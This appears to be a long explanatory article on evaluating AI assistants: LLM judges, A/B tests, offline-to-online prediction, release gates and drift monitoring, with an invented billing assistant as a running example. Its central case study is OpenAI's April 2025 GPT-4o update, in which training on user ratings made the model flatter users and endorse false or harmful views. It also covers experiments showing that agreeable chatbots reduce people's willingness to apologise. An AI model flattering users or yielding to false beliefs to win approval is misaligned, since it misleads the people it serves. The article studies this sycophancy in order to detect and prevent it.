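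Pinterest made its A/B tests of search relevance more precise by changing how it grades results and chooses searches. In *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search*, Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2026) explain that clicks are a poor guide to relevance because they also depend on where a result appears and how it looks. Pinterest therefore grades the top 25 results for the same searches in both arms of a test. When people did the grading, the samples were too small to detect changes in relevance below about 1.3% to 1.5%, or to show effects on particular kinds of search. A fine-tuned model now does the grading for about a five-thousandth of the price per label, so the team can afford to include more searches. It also chooses them so that every topic and level of popularity is properly represented. The smallest detectable change is now 0.25% or less,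 mostly because of the better choice of searches.

Pinterest's model is far from a perfect grader, with a weighted kappa of only 0.507 against human labels. But the average error in its estimate of the difference between the arms was close to zero, because it graded both arms a little too generously by the same amount.

The billing team could do the same. The judge described earlier would flag about 5.3% of the current version's replies and 5.7% of the candidate's. Detecting that difference would take about 71,000 answers per arm, or ten days, compared with 24 weeks for thumbs-down ratings when only serious failures double. The judge can also flag a false rule before customers notice it.

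The judge's error rates may differ between versions, and even a small difference matters here. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of the current version's sound replies but only 4.7% of the candidate's, nearly all of the gap between the arms would disappear. Having a person check the flagged replies is safer, but a ten-day test would produce about 7,800 of them, so the team would probably check a random sample from each arm.

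## When users' clicks and ratings reward a worse answer

A larger A/B test measures a metric more precisely, but that doesn't help if the metric rises when the product gets worse. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had this problem more than a decade ago.

### How a bug made Bing look better

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some users in an experiment very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Microsoft's two main long-term goals for Bing were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success.

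People who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads looked more relevant beside such bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere. They split the number of searches into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{searches}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{searches}}{\text{session}}$$

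A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users. Searches per session should usually fall when results improve, but they also fall when people give up. Sessions per user should rise when results improve, because satisfied people come back, so the researchers recommend sessions per user as the key metric.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each user has ten sessions a month with two searches in each, or 20 searches. A bug that raises searches per session to 2.2 raises the total to 22. If users then lose patience and come back only eight times a month, the total falls to 17.6. A test that ended before they lost patience would show only the gain.

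Sessions per user would be a poor metric for the hypothetical billing assistant, because a customer may return the next day with the same problem or be satisfied and never return.

Bing's users could tell that their results were bad and would probably have said so if asked. OpenAI had a harder problem in April 2025, when users in its A/B test liked the worse version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

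GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. An update made it noticeably more sycophantic, which means that it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists four kinds of check that the company ran before a release:

- offline evals of skills such as maths and coding, and of chat performance and personality;
- spot checks, or "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spent a long time talking to the model;
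- safety evals, which could block a release but mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide;
- a small A/B test, which compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage.

The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI believes the ratings signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

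An invented example shows how this can happen. A customer demands a refund that the billing company's policy rules out. One reply explains the rule, and another tells the customer that they have a strong case. The main signal gives the plain reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the signal for users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the total rewards are

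$$\text{plain: } 0.8 - 0.3w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3w$$

At a weight of 0.2, the plain reply scores 0.74 and the flattering reply scores 0.66. At weights above one third, training rewards flattery, even though the main signal still scores the plain reply higher.

The A/B test also counted thumbs ratings. It was therefore a weak check on this fault, because training had already pushed the model towards answers that earn good ratings.

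The offline evals generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release eval for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update on 24 and 25 April because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

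Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Their report differs from OpenAI's account in several places:

| | OpenAI's account | The New York Times report |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it | Four employees said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily |
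| Expert testers | Some felt that something was off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the team found HH "off"; three employees said that it set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
| Cause | Several changes combined, probably including the new signal | Training gave too much weight to conversations that users had liked |
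| Replacement | An earlier version with more balanced responses | GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic |

The most important difference between the accounts is what the testers knew. OpenAI says they had a vague impression, which the company should have taken more seriously, while the employees say a team had already identified the fault and the company followed the metrics anyway. Both could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal testing.

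The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to. According to the Times, OpenAI returned to GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. It's unclear from these cases how much sycophancy contributed, but HH was in general use for only a few days, so it probably explains few of them.

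Within two days, users' complaints exposed flattery by ChatGPT that their ratings had not revealed. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", for example, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. A few people who recognise flattery and post examples can alert a company even if most people enjoy it, but they barely affect an average rating.

### Experiments on agreeable answers

OpenAI hasn't published the data from its A/B test, but researchers have run experiments on the same question. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict in which members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI-written reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the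 third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

| Effect of the agreeable AI, in points on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
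| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these effects were statistically significant. A company that ran this as an A/B test and looked only at the last two rows would release the agreeable version. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after the critical response, compared with 50% after the agreeable one. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply significantly changed how they judged the conflict.

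The experiments compare two extremes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Nobody had established who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, so the disapproving chatbot may have given some people worse advice than the agreeable one. People would also be expected to prefer approval to condemnation. The researchers considered a neutral version, but people often took neutral replies as approval.

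Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The agreeable chatbot got higher ratings for understanding and helpfulness throughout. But its users were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

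In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

The harm looks smaller when the agreeable chatbot is compared with a neutral one. In another of their studies, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the critical AI making people more apologetic, but this isn't certain because the two teams asked different questions.

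Neither experiment had a version that was clearly more accurate. Naveed and Fain (2026) created one in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* by telling GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy ahead of agreement. They compared it with the default model, which had no such instructions, and with two sycophantic versions. When a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers to factual questions, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

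The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions and 198 others use one to get feedback on emails. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the default, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. With only about 50 people per version in each study, small differences may have gone undetected. Participants also had little chance to benefit from the accurate version's main advantage, because they were discussing opinions and drafts instead of looking up facts.

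Ratings of real conversations fit this pattern. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with signs of actual harm, ones that only risked distorting a user's beliefs, and ones in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. All three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Unlike the experiments, this can't show that the risky answers caused the better ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers.

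They also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and helps to train assistants. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement, with 32 responses to each. Choosing the response that the preference model scored highest did not change the share of risky answers much. Preference models may be less biased than raw ratings, but this one did little to correct the bias.

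People often don't recognise sycophancy. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, AIs rarely told users outright that they were right (Stanford University, 2026). In one scenario, a user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Someone who takes this for a balanced opinion has no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

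### The case for trusting users

Experts can also be wrong about what people need. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metrics they were meant to improve. A company that ignored its users would release many useless changes and reject some good ones. This is weaker evidence against OpenAI's testers, though, because people who propose an idea are predicting how users will react to it, while a tester who notices flattery is describing what the model has just written.

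Some users also have good reasons to value agreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that several users saw ChatGPT's validation as emotional support during distress. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse, and some credited it with saving their lives. These are users' own accounts, so they can't show whether a supportive but more candid assistant would have helped as much. A letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), raises the concern that making AI less sycophantic may also make it seem less empathetic.

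People are selective about when they reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Agreement is appropriate, for example, when a customer is right about a refund. Ratings therefore still contain useful information despite their bias.

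OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) similarly argues that people who return daily, weekly or monthly show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is plausible for tasks where people can check the result, such as writing code that has to run, but less convincing for personal advice. According to the employees who spoke to the Times, HH also brought more people back each day, so the kind of metric that Kohavi and colleagues recommended for Bing would have favoured the worse version of ChatGPT.

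### What each remedy could catch

A longer test helps when people eventually notice that a product has served them badly. Bing's users would probably have noticed, but the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study still gave the agreeable chatbot better ratings after three weeks. In such cases, a long-term metric has to measure something other than approval or use. The hypothetical billing company could count the customers who request a refund after the deadline because the assistant told them they still could. That count would rise if the assistant gave customers false rules, even if every misled customer had liked the reply.

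Asking users later has a similar limit, because it works only for people who have discovered the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted a false belief kept believing it. A survey sent after the refund deadline could identify many customers the billing assistant had misled, but a survey of people a chatbot had talked out of apologising might find mostly satisfied users.

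A specific eval doesn't depend on users noticing anything. For the billing assistant, the team could ask the same question in three ways:

| Invented customer's message | Correct answer | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I get a refund for a charge from 20 days ago?" | No | Knowledge of the rule |
| "I know I have 30 days. Can I get a refund for a charge from 20 days ago?" | No | Agreement with a false belief |
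| "Are you sure? I still think it's 30 days." (after a correct first reply) | No | Giving way under pressure |

Suppose the assistant passes 95% of neutral questions but only 80% of questions in which the customer states a false belief. If the second kind makes up 5% of the test cases, the overall pass rate is 94.25%, less than a point below the rate on neutral questions. An assistant could easily score well on a general eval despite a serious problem with sycophancy. The eval also needs cases in which the customer is right, because otherwise an assistant that contradicts everyone would get full marks.

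For disputes without an agreed answer, Naveed and Fain used pairs of stories that told the same conflict from opposite sides. They counted how often a model told both people they were not in the wrong. This can show whether a model tends to side with whoever is asking, even if the evaluators can't decide who is right.

The cases should also include what the product would know about the user, because an eval that uses blank accounts could underestimate sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared responses with and without information such as a profile from the model's memory. Models tended to agree more when they had this information, though the effect varied between models. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect.

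A specific eval can only test for a fault that somebody has thought of. Expert testers can notice new faults, which is the best argument for letting them block a release. But they will also raise false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 5% of a company's updates are seriously flawed, and its testers object to 70% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would object to 22.5% of all updates, and only about one in six of those objections would be to a flawed update.

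If every objection from testers cancelled an update, the company would lose nearly a fifth of its updates for no good reason. It makes more sense to block the update temporarily while the testers explain what bothers them and the team writes cases to test it. In April 2025, the team could have turned "it feels off" into a small sycophancy eval. The Times reports that OpenAI was already working on such evals, and that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

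### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy evals to its release process. It also said that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B tests look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. In August 2025, it said that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but it gave no figures.

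That month it also released GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

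Some users complained that the new model was colder. According to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff in an October 2025 message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures on which HH had looked better, though it isn't necessarily a bad target.

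Naveed and Fain's results from November 2026 suggest that sycophancy remains a problem in at least one newer OpenAI model. On questions about opinions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time without special instructions, and 54.8% of the time when told to prioritise accuracy. That model is small and may behave differently from ChatGPT. The researchers also didn't test GPT-4o, so we can't tell from their figures whether OpenAI's changes have made its models less sycophantic. Running HH, GG and the current ChatGPT through the same eval would give a much clearer answer.

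## Using offline evals and A/B tests together in a release decision

Agreement between offline evals and an A/B test doesn't prove that a new version is better. Both looked good before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. How often they agree still matters, because a team can usually run far more evals than A/B tests. If offline scores predict online results, the team can use them to choose which versions to try on customers.

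### How well offline scores predicted A/B tests at Meta

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an AI assistant that Meta had already released. The study checked offline predictions against the results of 27 A/B experiments, which contained 489 comparisons between a new version and an existing one. The changes ranged from newly trained models to edited prompts. Each experiment took seven days and could settle only a few of the comparisons that teams wanted.

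Their prediction has three parts:

- A classifier, trained on logged conversations, scores how likely the user is to start a new session within six hours.
- Both versions answer the same 4,832 cases, taken from real conversations, and the classifier scores their answers.
- A formula turns the difference in scores into a predicted change in engagement, meaning how much people use the assistant. It also uses three other features known before the test. One is whether the new version's model belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier.

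The prediction can fail at any link in this chain. A quick return may be a poor sign of engagement over a week, the classifier may misjudge kinds of answers it never saw in training, and the cases may not resemble what users ask during the experiment. Li and colleagues tested only the chain as a whole, but they advise checking the links in that order, because better cases won't fix a classifier that learned the wrong thing.

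The system makes a call when the 95% interval around its prediction lies entirely above or below zero, and otherwise abstains. A call is correct if the A/B test finds a significant change in the same direction. Precision is the share of calls that are correct, and recall is the share of significant A/B results that the system called correctly. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct calls}}{\text{calls made} + \text{significant A/B results}}$$

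The main test applied the formula, unchanged, to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The formula predicted 75 significant changes, and 58 of those predictions were correct. The A/B tests found 68 significant changes, so F1 was 2 × 58 ÷ (75 + 68) = 81.1%.

| Comparisons | Method | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Classifier score alone | 72 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
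| | Full formula | 75 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| 35 between different tiers | Classifier score alone | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| | Full formula | 33 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| 78 within one tier | Classifier score alone | 40 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| | Full formula | 42 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from comparisons between models of different tiers, where the classifier alone nearly always predicted the wrong direction. In an earlier batch of experiments, the tier alone was enough to predict the direction correctly in all 22 such comparisons. But a team editing a prompt is usually comparing two versions in the same tier. Within a tier, the formula's advantage was only 3.7 points, and it ranged from 0 to 11.1 when the researchers resampled the experiments, so it may not be real. Of the 42 within-tier comparisons, 17 had no significant A/B result.

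That is still good enough to help decide which prompts to A/B test, since none of the calls got the direction wrong. Letting the classifier abstain probably helps avoid such errors. On 286 earlier comparisons, forcing it to make a call every time raised the number of wrong directions from 8 to 18.

The researchers made each prediction before its experiment but chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after seeing the results. Comparisons from the same experiment can share users, so the 113 comparisons amount to fewer than 113 independent pieces of evidence. The average F1 score across the eight experiments, weighted equally, is 63.0%.

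The larger limitation is that the predictions are about engagement. A user who comes back within six hours may have found the assistant useful or may still have the same problem. Li and colleagues write that engagement is not user welfare and that nobody should use their predictions as a criterion for release.

For the same reason, an eval with a poor F1 may still measure quality well. Five other tools used at Meta, a mix of model judges and rule-based checkers, scored between 0% and 46.7% on 157 comparisons where the formula scored 72.4%. A judge could correctly identify the more accurate answers and still fail to predict which version people would use more.

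### A weaker link at GitHub Copilot

Microsoft's results are less encouraging. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, describe a model that suggests edits while a programmer types, and compare scores on five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 A/B experiments. None of the links they report between an offline score and an online metric was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. They analysed two phases of development separately, with at most ten experiments in each, so they could easily have missed a real link.

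A model can score better on a benchmark and still give users a worse experience. On one benchmark, models that did better in simulated editing sessions also tended to have more suggestions dismissed by users, with rank correlations of 0.84 in the first phase and 0.60 in the second. A model that makes more suggestions has more chances to match a good edit in the benchmark, but it can also interrupt users more often.

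The software around the model matters too. In one experiment, the final model raised dismissals by 12.2%. In another, the same model lowered them by 10.1% after engineers changed how the editor displayed its suggestions, although this decrease was not significant after correction. A benchmark that scores only the model's output would give the same result in both cases.

Staff who tried the models found a fault that neither the benchmarks nor the A/B tests had revealed. The model sometimes wrote the right code in the wrong place, for example by putting a password field before the email field instead of after it. The team then wrote 19 test cases covering such faults and used them to screen later models.

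The billing team can't assume that its offline scores relate to A/B results the way Meta's or Microsoft's do. It can record an offline prediction before each A/B test and compare it with the result, but at about 17 tests a year it would need more than a year to match Microsoft's 20 experiments.

### Why a general release hides the effect of quality

Once everyone has a new version, it is harder to tell whether better quality changed how people use it. No comparable group still uses the old version, and advertising, press coverage and seasonal demand often change at the same time. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026), a paper from Google, proposes comparing people who use the same version for different tasks.

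Suppose an update improves a model's coding by 10 points and its writing by 2. Someone who spends 90% of their time on coding and the rest on writing gets an improvement of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 points, while someone who spends 10% on coding gets 2.8. Both received the update on the same day, so if use grows more among people who mostly code, the improvement in quality is a plausible cause. The method uses each person's mix of tasks from before the update, because people may do more coding once the model gets better at it.

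Tribbia tested the method only on simulated data, covering 100,000 users over 26 weeks. The true effect of quality on active days was 1.0, and the method estimated 0.81 to 0.88. Correcting for errors in measuring people's mix of tasks raised the estimate to 1.02. Ignoring the differences between versions gave 0.63, and using people's current mix of tasks gave 0.62. However, the correction made the estimate for session length worse, moving it from 0.396 to 0.459 when the true value was 0.4.

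Synthetic data can show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real users. The main assumption is that use by coders and writers would have followed the same trend without the difference in quality, after allowing for characteristics such as their earlier use. If many employers started requiring coders to use AI that month, the method could wrongly attribute the increase to the model.

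### The dispute over evals and A/B tests

Companies that sell testing tools disagree about which kind of test should come first. Li and Goyal (2025), writing for Braintrust, which sells eval software, argue in *A/B testing can't keep up with AI*: "When you can use evals instead of A/B tests, you should." They say A/B testing assumes that variants take a lot of work to build, whereas a team can now generate dozens and score them immediately. They would keep A/B tests for questions such as how users react to a slower model.

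Raindrop's reply, *Thoughts on Evals*, recommends running about 100 test cases to catch known problems, then releasing to a small sample of users. Its best argument is that teams build evals from failures they have already found, so evals can't reveal failures nobody has thought of. Raindrop sells monitoring software, and the reply acknowledges this interest.

Testing many variants quickly can make one look better than it is. If a team tested 20 variants, each with a true pass rate of 90%, on separate sets of 200 cases, the best would score about 94% by chance. The team would have to test the winner again on new cases before believing the gain.

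Raindrop's claim that A/B tests give results within hours holds only for products with enough traffic. If the candidate received 1% of the billing assistant's traffic, it would take nearly six weeks to collect the 5,850 answers needed to detect its extra serious failures. With a thousand times the traffic, collecting them would take about an hour, and grading them would add to that.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, became an example in this argument because of a claim that its developers used no evals. Anthropic says they began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users, and later added evals, first for narrow behaviors such as conciseness and file edits, then for harder ones such as writing unnecessarily complicated code.

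Hamel Husain, who defends evals and teaches a course on them with Shreya Shankar, recommends reading real users' conversations before writing any evals, in Lenny's Newsletter's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*. Raindrop describes its own approach as essentially the same. Willison (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, quotes Husain's estimate that systematic evaluation took up 60–80% of development time on his projects.

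Expert use and fast online tests suit products that have plenty of traffic and users who notice mistakes quickly and can undo them. With a coding assistant, for example, a programmer often discovers within minutes that a suggested change has broken a program, and the assistant's developers are themselves expert users. But a security flaw could go unnoticed for months, so security needs its own eval.

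The billing assistant has little traffic by comparison, its worst errors are expensive, and a customer may not discover one until the next charge. Staff who use the assistant themselves are also unlikely to notice a false refund rule, because they have no refund at stake. The assistant therefore needs systematic evals before any customer sees a new version, and online tests afterwards to measure what the evals can't.

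### A release procedure for the billing candidate

Microsoft's Copilot team starts with its smallest test, running the 19 cases on many saved copies of a model. It tries the promising ones on the four larger benchmarks, then has staff use the best of those before any A/B test. To be released, a model must achieve its intended improvement without a significant decline in any of the metrics chosen as guardrails. Even then, the team delays release if the results are too uncertain or if staff find an unacceptable fault. The team put 24 candidates into A/B tests and selected two for release.

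*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar order for the software company FlowX.AI. A new version must be significantly better than the old one offline before it receives a share of live traffic, for instance 10%. This rule can let a version go live that is better than the old one but still not good enough. In the paper's illustrative example, a fix that raises a system's correctness from 72% to 88% goes live, although the stated target is 90%.

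For the invented billing assistant, the team sets three requirements before it sees any results:

| Purpose | Test | Requirement | Candidate's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen out weak versions | 200 random questions | The whole 95% interval is above 85% | 92%, interval 87.4% to 95.0%: continue |
| Veto unsafe versions | 550 questions about refund and cancellation rules | The whole 95% interval is below 5% false rules | 44 false rules (8%), interval 6.0% to 10.6%: stop |
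| Measure the benefit | A/B test with a sample of replies graded | Fewer customers need staff to resolve the same question, and no guardrail metric gets worse | Not run |

The earlier limit of 0.5% of all replies is equivalent to 5% of replies to questions about rules, assuming these questions make up 10% of the traffic and account for every serious failure. The team should also read some replies to other questions in case serious failures occur there too.

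The candidate stops at the second step despite its higher pass rate. With 550 questions, it has about an 85% chance of clearly failing that step, and in almost all other cases the result is "not enough evidence", which also blocks release.

The veto has to apply regardless of the other results. The candidate has the better pass rate and would probably get fewer thumbs-down in an A/B test, so a team that released whichever version did better on most tests would choose it. The veto also comes before the A/B test because the test would harm people. Over two weeks with half of the traffic, the candidate would give about 800 customers a false rule, compared with 400 for the current version on the same traffic.

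The current version doesn't pass the veto either. If its answers contained false rules in 22 of the same 550 cases, the interval for its failure rate would run from 2.7% to 6.0%, so the team couldn't tell whether it met the limit. Keeping the current version avoids doubling the serious failures, but the team still has to reduce them.

Other versions will produce different conflicts, and the team can agree in advance how to handle them:

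| Conflict | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| The evals look good, but the A/B test shows harm | Keep the old version and compare replies, speed and display. Add cases for any fault that the evals missed. |
| The A/B test looks good, but an eval gets worse | Read the failed cases. Correct the eval if it is wrong, and otherwise treat the decline as real. |
| All the scores look good, but expert testers object | Pause the release and turn the objection into test cases. |
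| The A/B test finds no clear difference | Release only if the test was large enough to rule out important harm and there is another reason to change, such as lower cost. |

Evals can be wrong in either direction. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's own evals didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built a new eval that covered those tasks. The billing team should be just as willing to correct its general quality eval, but good ratings don't justify relaxing the limit on false rules.

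The billing candidate could still be useful in the narrower role described earlier, in which staff answer all questions about refund and cancellation rules. The team would first have to test how reliably the software recognises those questions.

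## Watching quality after release

A feature that passed every test can get worse after release, even if nobody at the company changes it. Drift is a change over time in a feature's quality, in what users ask it, or in how the team measures its quality. Suppose a billing assistant gave 90% good answers at release, but three months later the weekly grading shows 86%. Before trying to fix anything, the team has to find out whether the assistant, the users' questions, or the grading changed.

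### Five causes of drift and how to tell them apart

| Cause | Invented example at the billing company |
|---|---|
| The model changes, or the servers that run it | The provider puts a newer model behind the same name |
| The company's own prompt or code changes | A new line in the prompt asks for short replies, and the assistant stops giving refund dates |
| Users ask different things | A price rise brings a wave of refund questions |
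| The facts change | The refund window becomes 21 days, and the assistant still says 14 |
| The rubric or the judge changes | A new judge model fails replies that the old one passed |

In the last case, customers get the same answers as before and only the score has changed. It makes sense to rule this out first, because the other checks depend on the grades. The team can regrade stored answers from three months ago with today's rubric and judge. If they score lower than they did originally, the grading has changed.

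The next check uses reference cases, a fixed set of questions that the team regularly runs through the live product. If the failure rate rises by more than chance would explain, something in the feature has changed. The team can then rerun the cases with its old prompt and code. If the score recovers, the edits to the prompt or code caused the drop. If it stays low, the model or the servers are more likely to be the cause.

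If the reference cases hold steady while the live score falls, the questions may have changed. In the earlier example, the assistant passed 72% of questions about refund and cancellation rules and 92% of the rest. If a price rise takes questions about rules from 10% of traffic to 30%, the overall rate falls from 90% to

$$0.3 \times 72\% + 0.7 \times 92\% = 86\%,$$

although the assistant is as good at each kind of question as it ever was. Reweighting the new results by the old shares of traffic gives 90% again, which identifies the cause. An analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by Anthropic gives an idea of how fast use can shift. It estimates that the value of a typical task, judged by what similar freelance jobs pay, rose by about 25% in the seven months to April 2026. If more valuable tasks are also harder, a coding assistant could improve over such a period and still fail more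 often.

Changed facts are easy to miss because the reference cases go out of date along with the assistant. If the refund window changes but the case and the assistant's answer both still give it as 14 days, the case passes. Each case should therefore include the policy it depends on, so that whoever changes the policy knows which cases to update.

Changing the judge can change which outputs rank highest and erase differences between their scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes replacing Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a judge of proposals, with everything else kept the same. 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, and the new version gave a single score to 93% of all proposals. A team can correct for a judge that has become uniformly stricter, but it can't recover the differences between proposals that now get the same score. Rewording a judge's prompt also counts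 as changing the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on separating a judge's drift from the system's, includes an experiment that keeps the judge's model the same but changes its instructions to describe it as "exacting" and "skeptical".

### Evidence that models change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of a changing model service, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4's average answer to these questions shrank from 638 characters to four because it no longer worked through the steps the prompt asked for. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

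*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a widely read reply, objects to both measures. The study's first version tested only prime numbers. When the critics added composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", whatever the number. Much of the apparent drop therefore came from a change in the model's default answer. In the code test, the June version added text around its code, and the researchers counted that as a failure without checking whether the code itself was correct.

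Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the fall from 84% to 51% was measured on this balanced set. This result seems to contradict the critics' result, but both may be right because the critics had left out composites with small factors. Many of the added numbers are even or divisible by 5, and the March version could recognise those as composite.

The critics conclude that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing showed a loss of capability. They add that this does little to help a company whose product has stopped working. A program that runs the model's code automatically will crash on the extra text, even if the code itself is good. The study's strict measure was reasonable for a team monitoring such a product.

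The study compared two versions with different dates in their names, so it could not show that a model had changed while keeping the same name. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT the same questions every day or every month, and Chen and colleagues describe most of the changes it found as below 5%.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models. Each time, they asked for one token of output and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between requests, for the reasons given earlier, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests and flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. At GPT-4.1's prices, watching one endpoint this way costs 14 cents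 a year.

No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier cases, but two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method also can't show what changed or whether the answers got worse. It works only where a provider returns probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely, since even a slight change in the model will alter how often each one appears.

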